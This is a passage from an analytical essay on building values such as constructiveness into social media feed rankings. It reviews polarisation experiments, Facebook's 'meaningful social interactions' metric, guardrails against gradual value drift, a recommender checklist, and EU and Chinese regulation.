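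Harm to small groups is harder to detect. Estimates for a group that makes up 5% of a sample are about four and a half times less precise than estimates for the full sample. In an experiment the size of the Challenge, a harm to that group would have to be around 0.1 SD, nearly four times the average effect on polarisation, to have an even chance of being detected. People recovering from eating disorders, for example, could do badly in a feed that looked harmless overall. The team should decide before the test which groups it is most worried about, recruit extra people from them, and interview some of them, since the survey questions may not cover the harm they suffer.

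### Would the effects be larger across a whole platform?

Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect more from a platform that adopted such a ranking for everyone:

1. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants kept seeing their usual feeds there.
2. People who are less polarised tend to share less polarising posts, so a change in one person's feed could improve what their friends see.
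3. Creators would adapt. Politicians and journalists who lost their audience by being nasty might try something else.

The first reason is the most straightforward, though twice as much exposure won't necessarily have twice the effect. The third could be the most powerful, since European parties reportedly became more negative when Facebook's ranking rewarded negativity. But creators might learn to merely imitate constructive language, and annoyed users could move to another app. The experiment can't measure any of this, because it changed the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across the country. A better test would change the feeds of whole towns or countries at different times and compare them, but only the platform could run it.

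In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says that one-off attempts to reduce polarisation, such as a conversation or a quiz, narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 points, but that the effect wears off. The team calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. A platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely, but this claim goes too far because no one measured whether people's attitudes would stay changed for years. The team also admits that it didn't refine the rankings with users beforehand, so a more polished version might not make people's experience worse.

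### Removing hostile posts for a week

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported a shorter and more focused experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title. They used a language model to check political posts on X for the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

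The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no changes to their feeds for the first three. In one half of the study, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other half, it added about 11 hostile posts a day. The control groups kept their normal feeds. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 points colder.

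Feelings moved in opposite directions when exposure was raised and lowered, which makes it more likely that the hostile posts were the cause. The study detected no difference in effects between Democrats and Republicans, or in engagement between the treated and control groups. But the 2.1-point gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to about 4 points, and the final survey took place just a day after the experiment ended. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

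Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The Challenge's 1.5 points are therefore not directly comparable to this result, although Stray and colleagues present the two as similar. Roughly half of the Challenge's improvement seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Its effect on warmth towards opponents was probably well under half of what Piccardi and colleagues found.

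### Switching an algorithm off, and on

In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, limited reshared posts, or showed people less from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, even though the chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw.

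Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms don't affect politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, show why that doesn't follow. In the summer of 2023 they paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Since 24% had been using the chronological feed before, the researchers could test what happens when someone switches the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

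| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the last column could be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence continues after people stop using it. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, some people followed those activists, and they kept seeing the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. The Meta researchers tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, and by then it may already have influenced whom people followed.

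This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users, perhaps in wanting more control, and most of the evidence that participants stuck to their assigned feed is self-reported. The effects also seem to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The practical lesson for designers is to include new users in tests. If the newspaper removes its ranking for long-time users and nothing changes, it has learned little about how the ranking first affected them.

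Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. This seems to conflict with the Challenge's results, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that their study could have missed a change as small as 0.027 SD. The rankings also differed. A chronological feed removes both angry and good posts that the algorithm would have promoted, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts directly.

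### Turning down the loudest users

William Brady and colleagues tested another approach on Bluesky and reported the results in *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election* (*Nature*, 2026). According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they gave each of 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

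After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than people with the chronological feed. They also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting and sharing didn't change significantly. The new feed contained fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, and people who had it enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. In the Challenge, by contrast, some rankings made people's experience worse. This suggests that making a few loud accounts less prominent may annoy people less than adding unfamiliar posts to their feeds. But Bluesky's users lean left, and they may miss extreme posts less than users elsewhere would.

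In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the new feed makes no judgment about content and only represents users' voices more evenly, though representing them more evenly is itself a value judgment. According to Northwestern's account, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive posts more likely. If so, the researchers built part of the reduction in toxicity into the feed.

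The two accounts also disagree about whether the engagement feed made people underestimate or overestimate how much others in their network disapproved of toxic posts. Both say that it made people worse at judging this, but a platform would need to know the direction of the error to correct it.

### Is less polarisation a good aim?

Most of these experiments treat a fall in affective polarisation as an improvement. Stray and colleagues argue that strong hostility between parties makes people less tolerant, weakens support for democratic rules and can lead to violence. They acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence linking this hostility to undemocratic attitudes or violence. Their own rankings didn't detectably reduce support for violence, so the results so far are disappointing for anyone who wants less polarisation mainly to prevent violence.

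Some hostility is also justified. Suppose one party proposes to deport a woman's parents. If a new ranking makes her feel two points warmer towards that party, the change isn't obviously good for her or her country. A ranking that has similar effects on feelings towards both parties isn't necessarily good either, because the parties may not deserve the same treatment. People who cool towards their own party may be thinking more independently or just losing interest in politics.

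Stray and colleagues, like Ovadya and Thorburn, want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. But researchers can't use a feeling thermometer to distinguish constructive conflict from resignation.

A ranking that corrected false beliefs would be easier to defend. Challenging Stereotypes cites research showing that people think their opponents hold more extreme views than they do. If someone dislikes the other party because they are mistaken about what its voters believe, few people would object to correcting the mistake, and any remaining dislike would at least be based on what those voters do believe. The newspaper could ask supporters of the bypass what opponents want, compare their answers with what opponents say, and count greater accuracy as success, whether or not supporters felt warmer toward opponents.

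### What participants should agree to

University ethics boards approved the Challenge and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, and participants in all three browser and feed studies on X consented. The Challenge told recruits that it would make "small changes to which content you see on social media" and collect anonymised data about their experiences. It offered them $10 and a chance to win $500. The recruitment question described the aim as studying the effects of social media and improving the user experience, and didn't mention feelings about political parties.

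Researchers have a good reason to be vague about a study's purpose, because people who know it is meant to make them like their opponents may say that they do. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience. But this also means that the researchers changed people's political feelings without their noticing, which is what worries critics of feed algorithms. A fair compromise is to tell people beforehand that the study may affect their political attitudes and that some details must wait until it ends, then explain everything and let them withdraw their data.

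Showing one group extra hostile posts raises a harder ethical question, because the researchers expected the posts to make people feel worse, and they did. Anger while reading rose by about five points on a scale from 0 to 100. The harm was small and brief, and the result strengthened the case that such posts cause hostility. Adding dieting videos to teenagers' feeds as an experiment would be much harder to justify.

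Nobody asks the people who wrote the posts for consent. Chenyan Jia, who also worked on the experiment, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts down instead of deleting them because it was wary of censorship. With about 1,300 participants, hardly any author would have noticed a smaller audience. If a platform ran the same test on a tenth of its users just before an election, a candidate could lose a large part of their audience.

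Companies face weaker rules than universities when they experiment on people. In 2012 Facebook changed how many emotional posts nearly 700,000 users saw for a week, and it treated their acceptance of its general terms as consent. Platforms run too many A/B tests to ask permission for each, and testing a new button doesn't need outside approval. But a test that is designed to change political attitudes or could worsen someone's health should use volunteers and be approved by reviewers outside the company. The company and the reviewers should also agree in advance on what result would end the test early, because a team that has spent months on a ranking will be tempted to wait for more data.

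## Keeping the value in place after launch

Suppose the regional newspaper's tests go well, and it launches a feed in which constructiveness has a weight of 0.4. Engineers will keep changing the feed, perhaps several times a month, and the readers, the writers and the news will change too. A year later, the feed may be no more constructive than it was before the launch, even though nobody decided to give up constructiveness.

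### How a value disappears

To notice this, the newspaper needs two measurements: its classifier's average score for the posts people see, and human ratings of a random sample of the same posts each month. The main causes of decline leave different signs:

| Cause | What the newspaper would see |
|---|---|
| Later changes to the ranking undo the first one | Both scores fall, in steps that follow launch dates |
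| The classifier ages | The two scores drift apart, mostly on new subjects and new slang |
| Writers adapt to the score | The classifier's score holds up while the human score falls, and stock phrases spread among accounts that want a bigger audience |
| The readership changes | Survey answers shift overall but stay steady within each group of readers |
| Revenue falls and a manager cuts the weight | Both scores fall on the day of the cut |

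A classifier becomes less accurate as language changes. If an affectionate nickname for the council leader turns into an insult, a model trained a year earlier will still classify it as friendly. Stray and colleagues recommend regular surveys of users or raters, which can detect this drift and supply new training data.

A change in readership can easily be mistaken for a change in the feed's quality. Suppose 70% of long-standing readers and 50% of new ones say the feed is worth their time. If new readers grow from 10% to 50% of the audience, overall approval falls from 68% to 60%, even though approval within each group hasn't changed. The newspaper should ask what the new readers want rather than blame its last ranking change.

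Falling revenue is the easiest cause to identify if the newspaper logs every change to its weights. If a manager cuts the weight of constructiveness from 0.4 to 0.2 after a bad quarter, post A from the earlier example, which scores only 0.1 for constructiveness, replaces B at the top.

### Guardrails and small losses

The usual protection against later changes is a guardrail, which limits how far any one of them may reduce the chosen measure. Suppose 40% of the posts at the top of the newspaper's feed are constructive at launch, and the guardrail blocks any change that would reduce this share by more than 2% of its current level. Over the next year, engineers launch 20 changes that each reduce it by 1.5%:

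| Changes launched | Constructive posts | Total loss since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39.4% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 37.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 29.6% | 26.1% |

Each change obeyed the rule, but together they lost the feed about a quarter of its constructive posts. In practice, some changes would raise the share of constructive posts, but there is no reason to expect the gains and losses to cancel out. Teams mostly launch changes that increase engagement, and if angry posts get more engagement, those changes will tend to reduce that share. A short test may also miss a 1.5% loss. Stray and colleagues note that users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a new recommender, while many launch tests last a week or two.

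A fixed baseline limits the total loss from successive changes. The newspaper could compare the share after each change with the launch-day figure and allow a total loss of 5%, which sets a floor of 38%. The first three changes would leave the share at 38.2%, and the fourth would push it below the floor. The engineers could still launch the fourth change if they first recovered some of the earlier losses.

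But with a fixed baseline, the newspaper can't tell whether the ranking or the supply of posts has got worse. During a bitter election, the share could fall below 38% even if nobody touched the software. The newspaper can separate the two causes by keeping a randomly chosen 2% of readers on the launch-day ranking. Suppose that after a year the share is 36% for those readers and 26.6% for everyone else. Of the 13.4-point fall since launch, about 4 points came from the posts available and 9.4 from changes to the ranking.

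A comparison group doesn't exactly preserve the conditions before launch, because its members read posts by people who have adapted to the new ranking. If the newspaper scores both groups with the same ageing classifier, both scores can be wrong in the same way, so the newspaper still needs human raters. It also shouldn't deny the comparison group a fix that protects people from serious harm.

Outsiders can sometimes build a rough comparison group. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations with reactions to posts by 21 other pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose. Reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post, but the comparison makes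 it unlikely that the fall was simply due to people losing interest in Facebook. Meta had said it was reducing news and political content, so a fall was expected, but its size would have been much harder to predict, even from all 399 policy announcements that the researchers found from 2016 to 2025.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A company can also protect a measure after it has stopped representing the value. In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to strengthen relationships. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts that start conversations, and friends and family over publishers and businesses. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. On 31 January, Fortune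 (2018) reported that changes to the feed had cut that time by roughly 5%, although the new ranking was still rolling out.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. It measured success by giving 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other.

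Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 60 likes and two long comments would earn 120 points. An attack on a politician with 5 likes, 15 angry reactions and 20 long comments would earn 680. The points measured how much people interacted, and Facebook had assumed that more interaction meant better relationships.

According to the documents, the change had some of the intended benefits. Users found content from close connections more meaningful, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. But many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 thought their feeds had got worse. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Publishers and parties have an interest in blaming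 the algorithm, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that it was having unhealthy effects on politics and news.

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped using one part of its ranking formula for posts about civic issues and health. This part promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that reducing its influence limited false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to an internal memo, wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A fix could now be blocked for lowering MSI, the company's measure of "meaningful social interactions", even though its own researchers had found that the measure rewarded outrage.

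Facebook disputed this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but the narrower claim in the memos was that the change had made content on Facebook angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would exploit any such system and that a team worked on reducing the harm. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. He didn't discuss the 2018 change specifically, but Zuckerberg did, in a note reprinted in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He asked whether a company that put profit over people would have made a change it knew would reduce time on Facebook. This is a fair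 point about the original decision, though reducing time on Facebook can still be profitable if it keeps people from leaving. The point also doesn't explain the decision in 2020.

Later research from outside the company found that the change had a further side effect, a larger political share of posts. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, and estimated what the political share would have been without the change. The actual share was 15.5% higher than this estimate in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. If politics would otherwise have made up 16% of posts, these increases would take it to about 18.5% and 19.5%.

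The number of political posts barely changed, so their share must have risen because there were fewer posts about other things. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered those posts out. But they measured what pages and groups published, not what appeared in people's feeds, so a more likely explanation is that non-political pages posted less once they lost their audience. The researchers acknowledge that other events could also have contributed.

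### What a checklist can establish

A small company may not have data scientists to discover such problems, and a checklist at least gives it somewhere to start. Kompan, in *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*, presents one from KInIT's HERMES project, which ended in 2026. It has 23 items, most of which ask whether a system has a particular feature. Examples include:

- letting users edit the information used to profile them, or turn off personalisation permanently;
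- asking users to confirm a newly detected interest;
- not profiling people with sensitive information;
- collecting statistics that would show whether any group is at a disadvantage;
- explaining why an item appeared.

The second item would help the reader whose feed kept showing content about an illness after two weeks of searching. Other items are more questionable. Under one, a company would give a "positive explanation" of how useful the recommender is, which it could do with advertising.

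KInIT researchers developed the checklist with an e-commerce company. They held three-hour workshops with business staff, outsiders and developers, turned the participants' concerns into requirements, and had the participants validate the list. This is good evidence that the items reflect what those people cared about, but nobody tested whether a system with more of the features treats people better.

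Kompan also applied the list to two real services:

| Service | Yes | No | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Martinus.sk, a Slovak bookseller | 5 | 11 | 7 |

Kompan explains that some items require inside knowledge, so "N/A" seems to cover both features that don't apply and features an outsider can't see. For both services, the N/A items include profiling with sensitive information, paid content that conflicts with users' interests, and statistics on disadvantaged groups. These are among the most important items on the list, and only the companies can answer them.

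Even an honest "yes" on the checklist shows only that a feature exists. Both services got a "yes" for offering the "desired" amount of novelty, without a figure for how much that is. The checklist also doesn't rank its items by importance. A shop could score 22 out of 23 and fail only on sensitive profiling, which might matter more than everything else combined. The newspaper could use the checklist to find gaps, but it would need to add a measurement and a date to each answer and go through the list again after major changes.

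### What the EU requires

A law can require companies to answer some of these questions. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, imposes four duties that matter most here. All but the first apply only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Disclosure. All but the smallest online platforms must state in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. If users have a choice of rankings, they must be able to switch easily from the feed itself.
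- A non-profiling option. Each recommender must have at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.
- Risk assessment. Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact, platforms must assess risks to such things as fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
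- Audit. Independent auditors, paid by the platform, must check compliance at least once a year.

The non-profiling option doesn't have to be the default, and the law sets no quality standard for it. Platforms often offer a chronological or popularity-based feed, but a feed ranked only by constructiveness would also qualify, since it needs no data about the reader.

A platform could use the risk assessment to detect the gradual losses that a guardrail misses, but only if it compares each year with a fixed starting point. None of the newspaper's 20 small changes would have a critical impact, so a platform that made similar changes wouldn't have to assess any of them in advance.

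Assessing a risk doesn't reduce it either. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. It said the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram.

The Commission has recently begun to challenge recommenders themselves. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, breached the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that this was "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July, the Commission objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

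The most relevant case came on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more of the same. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials called the case EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. They said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but hadn't analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. TikTok disputes the findings and can respond before any final decision.

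After a final decision against a company, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest DSA penalty up to then (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). But that case concerned illegal and unsafe goods, which are easier to identify than a harmful sequence of individually legal videos.

### China's rules

China's Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect in March 2022. They resemble the DSA in some ways, but they also tell companies which values to promote:

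| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Very large platforms must offer a version without profiling | All providers must offer a version that doesn't target personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch recommendations off |
| Explanation | Main criteria and why they matter | Basic principles, purposes and main workings |
| Values | Platforms assess risks listed in the law and choose how to reduce them | Platforms must promote "mainstream values" |
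| Outside checks | Annual audits and supervision by regulators | Official inspections, and registration for services that can influence public opinion |

China's opt-out covers more companies than the DSA's, and users can also select or delete the personal tags that a service uses to target them. China's rules forbid systems that lead people into addiction or overspending, and they protect groups that the DSA's recommender rules don't single out, such as delivery workers whose orders an algorithm assigns.

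Neither opt-out lets people escape the platform's values, since even a feed that doesn't use personal data isn't neutral. In China, services must also use prominent places, such as home pages and lists of popular searches, to show content that fits mainstream values. A company there can't simply drop an official value when revenue falls, so the value is better protected against commercial pressure. But the state decides what counts as mainstream, and people who disagree have little power to change it, so a value can stay in place for years without being justified.

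### Who may revise a value

Companies also need a way to change the values they build in. Evidence may show that a value does harm, or people may come to care about something else. Stray and colleagues allow for this in the last of the seven steps they describe, but they don't say who should decide.

In practice, the company's leaders usually decide whether to keep a value in place. In January 2025, after Donald Trump's election, Meta ended its policy of showing less political content. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news then rose, especially for low-quality outlets. There were reasonable arguments for ending the policy, since it had also reduced the reach of good journalism, but the affected users and publishers had no vote.

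*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) repeats the call by Ekstrand et al. to share this power with the people affected. That seems right for decisions about what a value means and how much it counts, but a panel of readers can't approve every software update. The newspaper could let engineers retrain the constructiveness classifier as long as it still matches human ratings. A panel that included readers, reporters and people the paper writes about would have to approve any change to the definition of "constructive" and any cut in its weight below an agreed level. A panel like this could not remove protections for basic rights, such as the job site's rule against hiding senior posts from women.

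Editors would still need to be able to change the ranking immediately in an emergency, for example if it were spreading threats during a riot. Such a change should expire after two weeks unless the panel renews it.

Financial pressure is harder to deal with, because a panel can't make a newspaper solvent. If advertising collapses, the owners may have to accept a less constructive feed to keep the paper open. They should then publish the old weight, the new weight and the expected saving, and set a date to reconsider. They shouldn't redefine "constructive" to keep the score at 40%.
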